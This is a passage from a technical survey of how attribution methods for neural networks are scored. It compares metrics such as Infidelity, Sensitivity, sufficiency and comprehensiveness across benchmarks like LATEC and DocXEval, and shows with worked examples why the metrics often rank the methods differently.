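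Dynamask's perfect Sensitivity score of zero comes from its near-binary mask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar chose because it is easy to read. A small change in the input rarely flips a point from one extreme to the other, and a map that does not change has zero Sensitivity, whether or not it is accurate. Mercier and colleagues give the same explanation and add that near-binary scores are a drawback for ranking features.

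The Continuity scores suggest that some of these masks contain very little detail. On CharacterTrajectories, Dynamask's Continuity is 0.0014. Each input has 543 pairs of neighbouring time steps across its three channels, so the absolute differences along a typical mask sum to about 0.8. A complete switch from 0 to 1 would add 1 to that sum, so the average mask contains less than one full switch over time. It must therefore mark very long stretches, or whole channels, as uniformly important or unimportant.

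Dynamask's ranking reverses between metrics, and sampling noise is unlikely to explain why. It has the best Sensitivity on every dataset and the best Continuity on all but FaceDetection, but the worst mean score of the twelve methods for prediction agreement. On FaceDetection, it needs all of the data to restore 90% of the predictions, while Guided Backpropagation needs 2%. On UWave, it needs 61%, and no other method needs more than 33%.

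The broader finding that no method is best throughout also holds for networks other than AlexNet. *XTSC-Bench* (2023) compared six gradient-based, three perturbation-based and two example-based methods, using recurrent networks and temporal convolutional networks on synthetic time series. None of the methods designed specially for time series consistently outperformed the plain gradient-based and perturbation-based methods used as the reference.

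## Why would a metric favour one kind of method?

For any metric and input, some attribution map gets the best possible score. A method does well when the way it computes its maps brings them close to this ideal map, which differs between metrics. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, say that such a map "solves" the metric. A researcher can also turn any method into a metric on which that method scores best, by scoring every map on its distance from the method's own. A good score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the ideal map looks like.

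### The map with the lowest Infidelity

Infidelity is the easiest case because its ideal map has a formula. Write $\Delta(I) = f(x) - f(x - I)$ for the change in output when the evaluator subtracts the perturbation $I$. For a map $\phi$, expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(I^\top\phi - \Delta(I))^2\right] = \phi^\top M\phi - 2\phi^\top b + \mathbb{E}[\Delta(I)^2], \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[II^\top],\quad b = \mathbb{E}[I\,\Delta(I)]$$

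The derivative with respect to $\phi$ is $2M\phi - 2b$. Setting it to zero gives the ideal map, provided that $M$ is invertible:

$$\phi^* = M^{-1}b$$

This is the least-squares solution of a linear regression without an intercept, in which the perturbations predict the output changes. Yeh and colleagues derive an equivalent formula, in which the ideal map is a weighted average of integrated gradients between the perturbed inputs and the original. Substituting $\phi^*$ back shows how much any other map loses:

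$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathrm{INFD}(\phi^*) + (\phi - \phi^*)^\top M\,(\phi - \phi^*)$$

The first term is the unavoidable error for any map, which arises because the model isn't linear over the perturbations. The second is the map's distance from the ideal map. Both depend on the perturbations the evaluator chose.

Suppose first that the perturbations are small random noise. A smooth model is almost linear over a small enough distance, so $\Delta(I) \approx I^\top\nabla f(x)$. Then $b \approx M\nabla f(x)$, and the ideal map is the gradient.

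Now suppose that each perturbation resets one randomly chosen feature to its baseline $x'_i$. The matrix $M$ is then diagonal, each feature has its own separate regression, and the solution is

$$\phi^*_i = \frac{f(x) - f(x_{[i \to x'_i]})}{x_i - x'_i}$$

The ideal map is the drop in output divided by the size of the change. The drop in output is the FeatureAblation score, which Yeh and colleagues call "occlusion-1". Other perturbations lead to other known methods, as the next table shows for the pump with readings (0.5, 4, 2, 1).

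| Perturbation | Ideal map | For the pump | Method with the same content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small noise | Gradient | (3, 1, 0, 0) | Saliency, if it kept the sign |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 | Average gradient over noisy inputs | (3, 1, 0.32, 0) | SmoothGrad |
| One feature to baseline | Drop ÷ change | (3, 1, 1, 0) | FeatureAblation |
| Random groups to baseline, with Shapley weights | Shapley value ÷ change | (3, 1, 1, 0) | KernelShap |
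| All features to baseline at once | Any map that satisfies completeness | No single answer | Integrated Gradients, among others |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input. The pump's first, second and last scores stay the same because the model is linear in those readings or ignores them. Only the third reading has a ceiling, and its ideal score rises as the perturbations reach further below that ceiling.

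The last row uses a single perturbation, so $M$ is not invertible and many maps are ideal. A slope map of (0, 0, 0, 7.5) has an Infidelity of 0 because it predicts the full drop of 7.5 when all four readings go to zero, even though it gives all the credit to the reading that the model ignores.

### What this means for slopes and contributions

The ideal map contains slopes in all these cases, because the formula multiplies each score by the size of the change. This is why Integrated Gradients did so badly on the pump under the unadjusted formula. Nearly all of its error came from the second reading, the largest of the four.

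With small noise (a standard deviation of 0.1), Saliency has an Infidelity of 0 on the pump, a map of zeros has 0.10, and Integrated Gradients has 0.15. Integrated Gradients does worse than an empty map even though its contributions are correct for their baseline. If inputs are instead reset to zero and the formula for contribution maps is used, the solution no longer involves the division. The ideal map is then the drop itself, (1.5, 4, 2, 0), which is exactly what Integrated Gradients returned.

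As in the investment example, the two kinds of map differ even for a linear model. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that for $f(x) = w^\top x$, gradients and SmoothGrad return $w$, while Integrated Gradients, InputXGradient, LIME, KernelShap and Occlusion return $w$ multiplied by the input. They confirmed this with a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They recommend the first group for continuous data because only that group recovers the model's weights. That rule suits someone who wants to know the weights rather than what each feature contributed.

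Saliency is also at a disadvantage because it discards the sign of the slope. Where the true slope is negative, it predicts a change of the right size in the wrong direction, so its squared error for that feature is four times what a score of zero would give.

In *Time to Focus*, gradient-based methods had a slight lead on Infidelity. Small noise, which would make the gradient ideal, does not explain this lead well. GradientShap, which produces contributions rather than gradients, had the best mean rank, and ShapleyValueSampling, which uses no gradients, ranked above Saliency.

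The experiments of Yeh and colleagues suggest that so many methods had similar Infidelity there because all of them were far from the ideal. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the researchers removed square patches and compared several maps with the ideal map, which is the least-squares solution for those patches. The ideal map scored 2.27 and KernelShap 5.78. The contribution versions of three quite different methods, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, scored 15.99, 16.03 and 15.99. The researchers had rescaled each map to fit as well as possible, so differences in scale do not explain these results.

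### When a method resembles the metric

Han and colleagues generalise the idea beyond Infidelity by showing that eight common methods each fit a linear model to the network. The methods differ in the inputs they use for the fit and in how they measure the error. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the input, Integrated Gradients shrinks the whole input towards zero, and LIME, KernelShap and Occlusion switch features off. (Guided Backpropagation does not fit this description.) Each method gives the best linear approximation for its own set of inputs.

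So no method can be best for every set. Their "no free lunch" theorem states that, however well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least the distance between the network and the closest linear model. The proof constructs that neighbourhood around an input chosen to make the explanation fail, so it does not show that failures are common on realistic inputs. For a linear network, the distance is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any error.

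Their experiment is better evidence on that point. For 100 test inputs, they changed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. A smaller change in the prediction is better. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelShap, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and InputXGradient did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The results were consistent on a second dataset, on other networks and when they changed the highest-ranked features instead.

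Region size can have the same effect as the type of perturbation. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 methods under 20 metrics in a benchmark called LATEC. One metric, Region Perturbation, replaces regions of an image in order of importance. Occlusion, one of the methods, also computes its scores by replacing regions. If the regions have the same size and do not overlap, the metric repeats the operation that produced the map. Occlusion ranked high on this metric and lower on Deletion, Insertion and Pixel Flipping, which work with individual pixels.

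A small case shows how this can reverse a ranking. Take four readings, all equal to 1, a zero baseline and the model $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.8x_3$. The first two readings are interchangeable, as neighbouring points in a time series often nearly are. FeatureAblation returns (0, 0, 0.8, 0), because removing either of the first two alone changes nothing. Occlusion with two separate windows of two readings returns (1, 1, 0.8, 0.8). The evaluator now removes readings in order of importance, breaking ties by time, and averages the outputs after each step:

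| How the evaluator removes readings | FeatureAblation | Occlusion | Better (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.50 | 0.65 | FeatureAblation |
| In the same two windows | 0.50 | 0.40 | Occlusion |

Occlusion detects the joint effect of the first two readings, but it cannot separate the third reading from the fourth.

Klein and colleagues report that Region Perturbation tends to favour Occlusion even when the region sizes differ. Their evidence is the pattern of ranks, which they illustrate with one combination of dataset and network. They did not vary the region size to isolate the cause. Occlusion is also not always at a disadvantage on point-by-point metrics. In Mercier and colleagues' restoration test, it needed more data than FeatureAblation on three datasets, less on two and the same on one.

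In the extreme case, the method and the metric use the same calculation. Zhou and Shah studied a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One metric, deletion rank correlation, removes each word alone and correlates the drops in output with the attributions. Occlusion, as used in this study, also removes one word at a time and uses those same drops as its attributions. It therefore scored 1.000, the maximum, while the next best of the existing methods, LIME, scored 0.527.

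An unhelpful map can get a perfect score of this kind. Zhou and Shah give the example of a review that calls a film "great, superb and beautiful". Removing any one adjective may leave the prediction unchanged, so Occlusion can give all three an attribution near zero and still match the metric exactly.

### A constant map has perfect Sensitivity

For Sensitivity, the ideal map requires no knowledge of the model at all. If a method returns the same map $c$ for every input, then

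$$\mathrm{SENS} = \max_{\lVert y - x\rVert \le r}\lVert c - c\rVert = 0$$

If every entry of $c$ is also the same, Continuity is 0 too. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave, given the models that were plausible beforehand. A constant map is compatible with every model, so it is uninformative. Many popular methods also fail this test for complex models, but they become informative for simple ones, such as functions with small slopes and little curvature.

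An attribution map can be faithful to the model and still score poorly on robustness. If the model's slope changes near the input, a map of slopes has to change with it to stay accurate, which raises its Sensitivity. Dynamask's near-binary masks hardly change, so they score almost as well as a constant map, which has the best possible Sensitivity. *TimeREISE* attributes the differences in Sensitivity between methods to noise in the gradient-based maps.

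However, a method can have low Sensitivity without being less accurate. Yeh and colleagues describe a function of two features whose gradient flips between (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the gap between the features, $a$ and $b$, changes. The gradient is (1, 0) at (20, 11.9) but (0, 1) at (20, 12.1). Increasing $b$ from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. The gradient at the starting point predicts no change, while the average gradient of about (0.5, 0.5) correctly predicts the increase of 2 and hardly varies from one input to the next.

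The same happened with real networks. On handwritten digits, smoothing lowered the gradient's Sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its Infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. As the researchers widened the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0, Sensitivity kept falling, but Infidelity fell at first and then rose. Smoothing at first removes variation in the map that the model does not have over the distances tested, but too much smoothing moves the map towards an uninformative constant.

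### Three faithfulness metrics and three different winners

Faithfulness metrics can conflict with each other as well as with robustness metrics. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features for which a different attribution map scores best on each of three faithfulness metrics. One is Infidelity, and the other two come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models that explain a prediction by selecting a snippet of text, called a rationale. An evaluator can apply the two ERASER metrics to an attribution map by using its top $k$ features as the rationale $R$.

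**Sufficiency** keeps only the selected features and measures how much of the output is lost. A lower score is better, because the selected features should be enough to support the prediction:

$$\mathrm{SUFF} = f(x) - f(x^{R})$$

**Comprehensiveness** removes the selected features and keeps the rest. A higher score is better, because the prediction should depend on what was selected:

$$\mathrm{COMP} = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus R})$$

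In the example, every feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The example uses the following outputs:

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |

The output is 0 when only one feature or none is present. For Infidelity, the evaluator removes one feature at a time, each with equal probability, so the actual drops in output are 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the top two features of each map.

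| Map | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1, 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2, 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Map A reproduces the four individual drops exactly, so its Infidelity is 0. For map B, the squared errors are 100, 1, 1 and 0, which average 25.5. Map B scores best on sufficiency because features 2 and 3 alone still produce an output of 7, more than the pairs chosen by the other two maps. Map C scores best on comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 leaves an output of only 1.

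The rankings differ because the features interact. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the output by 2 and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. If the effects added up, map A would rank first on all three metrics. Sampling error can't be the cause because the scores are exact, and the difference between slopes and contributions can't be either, because every feature changes by exactly 1. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

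The example proves that such a reversal is possible, but it can't show how often one occurs. Zhou and Shah found much less conflict in their film-review network. They searched for the order of words that maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, building it up word by word and keeping the 100 most promising partial orders at each step. Both metrics were averages over all numbers of selected words. The resulting map beat five existing methods on both:

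| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Searched map | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Shapley values | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |

The five existing methods rank nearly the same in both columns (rank correlation 0.9). The searched map may not be the best possible on either metric alone, since the search targeted the difference between them. Even so, one map did well on both metrics for this network, and the ideal maps for two metrics can be similar in practice.

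### Three choices inside every metric

Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness metric by three choices. The evaluator decides which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to aggregate the assessments into a score. They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Five of them show the range:

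| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with random perturbations | Squared gap between predicted and actual change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random groups of features replaced | Drop in output, paired with the group's total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the selected features | Drop in output | One comparison only |
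| Sufficiency | The input with only the selected features | Drop in output, where less is better | One comparison only |
| Insertion | Inputs with the top features restored, at several sizes | Output | Mean |

The table also shows that the two metrics use the map differently. Infidelity tests every map on the same perturbations, using the map's scores to predict how the model's output will change. Comprehensiveness uses only the order of the scores, which determines which features are removed from the input. A method can therefore produce accurate scores but a poor selection of features, as with map A in the example.

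Changing one choice in a metric's design can alter the result. Comprehensiveness rewards only drops in the output, whereas a related metric, the prediction gap on important features, rewards changes in either direction. Removing a feature that is evidence against the prediction raises the output, so selecting that feature would lower a map's score on comprehensiveness and raise it on the prediction gap. This description covers only metrics that test a fixed model, not procedures that remove features and retrain the network.

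### Several questions, or one quantity measured badly?

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". An explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but an attribution map does not come with a definite claim to check. A reader can take it as a prediction of how the output will change, as a ranking of features, or as a selection of the most important ones. The selected features can be those the prediction depends on or those that are enough to support it. On this view, the choice between these readings must depend on the explanation's purpose. The researchers give the example of the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants.

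A competing explanation is that faithfulness is one quantity and each metric measures it imperfectly. Klein and colleagues lean towards this view, writing that all metrics approximate similar criteria. They recommend using a diverse set so that the result does not depend on any one mechanism.

Shanklin and colleagues dispute this reading. They argue that their descriptions reproduce each metric exactly, so the metrics differ in the quantity they define and not in how well they compute it. But an exact description of a metric doesn't show that its formula captures what people wanted to measure. Body mass index, for example, has an exact formula but is an imperfect measure of body fat.

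The four-feature model is a stronger example because all its relevant outputs are known, so more data or more careful sampling would not make the three metrics agree. To claim that two of them are wrong, one would have to name the quantity they fail to measure. "Which two features are enough?" and "Which two features can the model not do without?" are both clear questions, and they have different answers for this model.

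Some other disagreements are errors, as the rival reading claims. For example, two nearly identical maps can receive different Infidelity scores only because the evaluator drew different perturbations. Some metrics are also defective. Insertion rank correlation tests whether the output rises steadily as words return from least to most important. In Zhou and Shah's test, random attributions scored 0.599 on this metric and beat every real method. They traced this to a flaw in the metric, and few people would defend it as another legitimate meaning of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as the value that replaces a removed feature, could count as either part of the definition or a source of error.

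If the metrics are imperfect measures of the same property, averaging them can reduce error when their errors are independent, but metrics that remove features in the same way tend to share a bias. If they measure different properties, their average may not measure any of them, and the evaluator has to choose comparisons that suit the question being studied.

Yeh and colleagues tested a case where the question was clear. They trained two networks on images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, so that one network relied on the animal and the other on the caption. Sixteen people then tried to tell from attribution maps which half a network had used. The researchers defined Infidelity by removing one half or the other, which matches that question exactly. People were right 88% of the time with the map that minimised this version of Infidelity, compared with 53% for Integrated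 Gradients and 47% for the gradient. The study was small and the task had only two possible answers, but in this case the map that scored best on the metric was also the most useful to the participants.

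## Do metrics that claim to measure the same property agree?

In the four-feature model, two faithfulness metrics rank the same maps in opposite orders. Such disagreement is also common on real networks. In LATEC's image results, two faithfulness metrics disagree about which of two methods is better roughly 40% of the time, where 50% would mean the metrics were unrelated. But some groups of metrics agree closely, and some apparent conflicts between averages are not real disagreements.

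*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which proposes a way to document metrics, draws on eleven surveys of the field and lists five recurring problems. One is that researchers rarely acknowledge disagreements between metrics.

### An edge detector that outscored the attribution methods

In an early demonstration, Tomsett and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and compared four attribution methods on all 10,000 test images, 86% of which the network classified correctly. The methods were Saliency, InputXGradient, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition. DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values by passing differences from a baseline back through the network. Deep Taylor decomposition passes the output score backwards from layer to layer and never gives a pixel a negative score.

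They also included a simple edge detector, which marks where an image changes sharply. It doesn't use the network, so any resemblance between its map and the network's behaviour is a coincidence.

Their main metric is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average drop in output as the evaluator replaces pixels one after another:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

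Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets stand for the mean over all images. If the evaluator replaces the *most relevant pixels first*, as in Deletion, a high score is better. If it replaces the *least relevant pixels first*, a low score is better, because replacing the pixels that a good map ranks lowest barely changes the output.

Replacing the most relevant pixels first and replacing the least relevant first gave nearly opposite rankings. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, InputXGradient or DeepSHAP ranked highest, depending on what replaced the pixels, and the edge detector ranked low. When the least relevant were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best, DeepSHAP came third and InputXGradient came last. Random error can't explain this difference, because the confidence intervals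 around the averages were very narrow.

The edge detector ranked differently on a third metric, which Tomsett and colleagues call "faithfulness" and others call Faithfulness Estimate. This metric replaces one pixel at a time and computes the correlation between the drops in output and the attributions. The edge detector had the lowest average, although every method's average was close to zero.

The replacement colour also affected the most-relevant-first ranking, but not the least-relevant-first ranking. With the dataset's average colour, InputXGradient ranked first in the most-relevant-first test, and Saliency and deep Taylor decomposition tied. With random colours, DeepSHAP ranked first and Saliency moved ahead of deep Taylor decomposition.

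### Why the two directions disagreed

Tomsett and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which concerns edges. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, such as a clear sky. Replacing those pixels with the average colour removes little information that the network uses, so the output barely changes and the map scores well when the evaluator starts with the least relevant pixels. Replacing pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible, so a map that ranks edges highest does badly when the evaluator starts with the most relevant pixels. Random colours destroy edges more thoroughly, and both edge-like methods scored better on this second test when random colours were used.

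The second explanation concerns negative scores, which InputXGradient and DeepSHAP give to pixels that count against the predicted class. The evaluator treated the most negative pixels as the least relevant, although they may matter a great deal to the network. Both methods did worse than a random order in this test. However, the network gave 59% of the images a confidence above 0.99, which left almost no room for the output to rise when evidence against the class was removed. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods beat the random order.

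There is also a simpler reason why the two directions can disagree. Each run stopped after 100 replacements, and a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so one direction tests the top tenth of the ranking and the other tests the bottom tenth. A method can be accurate at one end and poor at the other. Suppose a model adds up four contributions of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the evaluator removes only one feature:

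| Map's order, most important first | Drop, most relevant first (higher is better) | Drop, least relevant first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 0, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3, 5, 1, 0 | 3 | 0 |

Each map contains one mistake, and each metric detects only the mistake at its own end.

### Agreement on single images

The averages do not show whether two metrics agree about individual maps. To find out, Tomsett and colleagues correlated the metrics' scores across images, separately for each method:

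| Pair of metrics | Saliency | InputXGradient | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate and most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Faithfulness Estimate and least relevant first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Most relevant first, with average and random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

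The researchers conclude that the metrics generally do not measure the same quantity. Even in the last row, where the metrics differ only in replacement colour, the value is well below 1.

The third row is easy to misread because a high score is good in one direction and bad in the other. If these are correlations between raw scores (the paper mentions no change of sign), the 0.77 for DeepSHAP means that the images on which it did well in one direction were mostly those on which it did badly in the other. The small negative numbers in the second row would also have to be read in reverse, as weak agreement. The DeepSHAP result may arise because some images are fragile, so that the network's confidence drops whichever pixels the evaluator replaces.

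A separate question is whether one metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. **Krippendorff's alpha**, a statistic from psychological testing, measures how far several raters agree:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed between the raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random ratings. Here each image is a rater that ranks the methods. Suppose the same method ranks first of three on two images, but the other two methods swap places. If we measure disagreement by squared differences in rank, $D_o$ is 0.67, $D_e$ is 1.6 and alpha is 0.58. With thousands of images, this version of alpha nearly equals the average rank correlation between pairs of images.

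The highest value that Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, when they replaced the most relevant pixels first, using the average colour and 100 steps. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The 0.48 is partly due to the edge detector, which ranked low on most images, and without it the value falls to 0.37. The highest value for Faithfulness Estimate was 0.18.

Alpha measures how consistent one metric is across images, not how well two metrics agree. Even when alpha is low, averaging over 10,000 images can still identify a clear overall winner. But that method will often not produce the best map for the particular image a user wants to understand.

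Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset, and they present their results as proof that metrics can be inconsistent, not as an estimate of how often they are.

### How often do faithfulness metrics disagree?

LATEC, the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, is large enough to estimate how well metrics for the same property agree. It covers three kinds of input (images, 3D scans and point clouds), with three datasets and three network architectures for each. Of its 20 metrics, 11 measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity.

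The benchmark covers 7,560 combinations of method, architecture, dataset and metric. On images, 14 methods work with all three architectures, and three that use a transformer's attention weights work with only one. These 45 pairs of method and architecture, tested on three datasets with 20 metrics, give 2,700 combinations. The scans add another 2,700, and the point clouds add 2,160 because only 11 of the 14 general methods were run on them.

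Klein and colleagues combine the datasets and architectures for each kind of input, then publish one ranking of the methods per metric. The table below summarises the image rankings of six methods under the 11 faithfulness metrics, with the mean and standard deviation calculated from the published ranks.

| Method | Best rank | Worst rank | Mean rank | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 1 (Monotonicity Correlation) | 12 (Infidelity) | 5 | 3.1 |
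| GradientShap | 1 (Insertion) | 11 (Sufficiency, Infidelity) | 6 | 3.5 |
| LRP Attention | 1 (Pixel Flipping, Region Perturbation, ROAD) | 17 (Sufficiency) | 8 | 6.0 |
| Raw Attention | 1 (Infidelity) | 17 (IROF) | 9 | 4.7 |
| LRP | 1 (Sufficiency) | 16 (ROAD) | 12 | 4.0 |
| KernelShap | 8 (Sufficiency) | 17 (Region Perturbation, Infidelity) | 14 | 2.7 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn, working back to the input. Raw Attention uses the weights with which a transformer combines parts of its input, and LRP Attention filters those weights by relevance. The metrics ROAD and IROF remove parts of the image.

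Three of the six methods rank first on one faithfulness metric and last or next to last on another. LRP ranks first on one metric and between 11th and 16th on the other ten. Raw Attention's ranks are spread over the whole range. LRP Attention ranks first on three metrics and 16th or 17th on three others, so a researcher's judgment of it would depend almost entirely on the metric they chose.

These are extreme cases. For an overall rate, one can take every pair of methods and every pair of metrics and count how often the two metrics put the two methods in opposite orders. For 13 of the methods and ten of the metrics (all except Guided Backpropagation, three methods based on activation maps, and Faithfulness Correlation), there are 3,510 such comparisons:

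| Comparisons included | Opposite orders |
|---|---|
| All | 40% |
| Pairs with at least one attention method | 47% |
| Pairs without attention methods | 35% |
| All methods, without the Sufficiency metric | 36% |

All ten metrics agree on the order of only two of the 78 pairs of methods. They rank DeepSHAP above KernelShap and above LIME. This count ignores the size of the differences in score, so some of the disagreements are probably about methods that are practically equal.

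Some pairs of metrics rank the methods similarly, while others rank them in nearly reverse order. Pixel Flipping and Deletion, which both remove the most important pixels first, have a rank correlation of 0.83 over the 13 methods, while ROAD and Sufficiency have a rank correlation of −0.81. The attention methods account for part of this negative correlation, but it is still −0.59 without them.

A shared name may explain part of the disagreement. LATEC's Sufficiency seems to be a newer metric that checks whether inputs with similar maps receive the same prediction, without removing anything. It appears to be different from ERASER's metric of the same name, which keeps only the selected features. A method could do well on LATEC's test and badly on every removal test. This would account for the odd results of Sufficiency, but not for those of LRP Attention on IROF, which removes parts of the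 image as ROAD does.

Robustness metrics also disagree. On images, Integrated Gradients ranks first on two of the six metrics, including the report's Sensitivity metric, and between 11th and 13th on the other four.

### Where the metrics agree

The same benchmark contains good evidence of agreement. Klein and colleagues measured agreement for each method with a Levene test, which checks whether two sets of numbers are equally spread out. The test compares the average distance of the numbers in each set from that set's centre.

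The researchers compared the spread of the ranks that a method received from all the metrics for one property with the spread of ranks drawn at random. With 17 methods, random ranks have a variance of (17² − 1)/12 = 24, or a standard deviation of 4.9. The researchers counted the metrics as agreeing if the method's ranks were significantly less spread out than that at the 10% level. They repeated the test for every combination of dataset and architecture and reported how often the metrics agreed.

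For KernelShap, GradientShap and DeepSHAP on images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases. For Occlusion, InputXGradient, DeepLIFT and the activation-map method ScoreCAM, they agreed in only about 27%, which is still more than the 10% that random ranks would produce. The amount of disagreement was similar for all the architectures and datasets, so an unusual network does not explain it.

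Not every ranking seems arbitrary. GradientShap, which LATEC calls Expected Gradients, was among the top methods for both faithfulness and robustness on most kinds of input, and Klein and colleagues recommend it as a first choice in many situations. DeepSHAP had an even better mean rank for faithfulness on images. Either method would be a fairly safe choice under most of the 11 metrics.

But the agreement on KernelShap is mostly that it does badly, and agreement is easier for a method at the bottom. No rank is lower than 17th, so an error can only move such a method up, while it can move a method in the middle either way. The reported averages also combine all three properties, including complexity, on which there was almost no disagreement. A failed test also does not prove that the ranks are random, because 11 metrics are a small sample and complexity has only three.

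Metrics can also agree because they share a flaw. All three complexity metrics rank GradientShap last and LRP first on images. The metrics also rate attention methods and activation-map methods as complex, although Klein and colleagues find those maps visually more localised and less noisy. They attribute this mismatch to all three metrics treating every pixel separately and ignoring whether the marked pixels lie together, so here they trust visual inspection more than the metrics' near-perfect agreement.

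### Document models in 2026

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, studied networks that read documents such as receipts, forms and scientific articles. Some of these networks use only the text, while others also use the page layout and the image. The study covers 13 methods, 17 metrics, eight datasets and four models, and reports how strongly the rankings from different faithfulness metrics correlate:

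| Metric | Agreement with the other faithfulness metrics |
|---|---|
| AOPC, ABPC, Faithfulness Estimate, Faithfulness Correlation, Sufficiency | Strong within this group |
| Sensitivity-N | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity Correlation | Weak, and only with Faithfulness Estimate |
| Infidelity, Monotonicity | None |

ABPC is the area between two removal curves. Sensitivity-N, despite its name, is a faithfulness metric. It compares the summed attributions of a group of features with the drop in output when the evaluator removes those features.

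Five metrics largely agreed, which is a more favourable result than LATEC's. The pattern was similar for document classification, word labelling and question answering. Occlusion, FeatureAblation and Raw Attention did best on faithfulness overall.

The agreement among the five metrics is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be, because all five remove the same groups of features (whole words or image patches) and replace them with the same baselines. Saifullah and colleagues also used those groups and baselines to compute the attributions. This makes the comparison consistent, but it gives the metrics a common source of error and may help methods such as Occlusion, which also work by removing features. For each type of input, the researchers tested several baselines and kept the one that reduced the model's performance least, reasoning that a larger loss probably came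 from out-of-distribution inputs.

Monotonicity and Infidelity, the two metrics that correlate with none of the others, have more basic problems. Monotonicity is either 0 or 1, and a single small irregularity in the removal curve makes it 0, as it was most of the time. Infidelity gave almost identical scores to every method except the two based on attention, much as it did on time series in *TimeREISE*. It also adds noise to the input, while the other metrics use a baseline, so it might disagree with them even if its scores were well separated. Saifullah and colleagues consider both metrics unsuitable for this kind of model.

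They also tested which differences between methods were statistically significant, using a Friedman test to check whether the methods differed at all on a metric and then pairwise tests to find which ones did. Many methods with clearly different average ranks were statistically indistinguishable. On Infidelity and Monotonicity, all or nearly all the methods formed a single indistinguishable group. If two metrics rank two methods from such a group in opposite orders, the metrics don't really conflict.

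Metrics can also disagree about the size of a difference without reversing it. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared three methods on 32 datasets under two faithfulness metrics. These are their averages for one group of models, those with an F1 score of 70 to 75%, on inputs that every model classified correctly:

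| Metric | FeatureAblation | KernelShap | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | 0.905 | 0.450 | 0.196 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.488 | 0.500 | 0.495 |

FeatureAblation ranks first on both metrics, by a wide margin on one but barely on the other. Pereira and colleagues suggest that Faithfulness Estimate favours it because the metric and the method perturb features in much the same way.

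### Language models, and a reversal that comes from averaging

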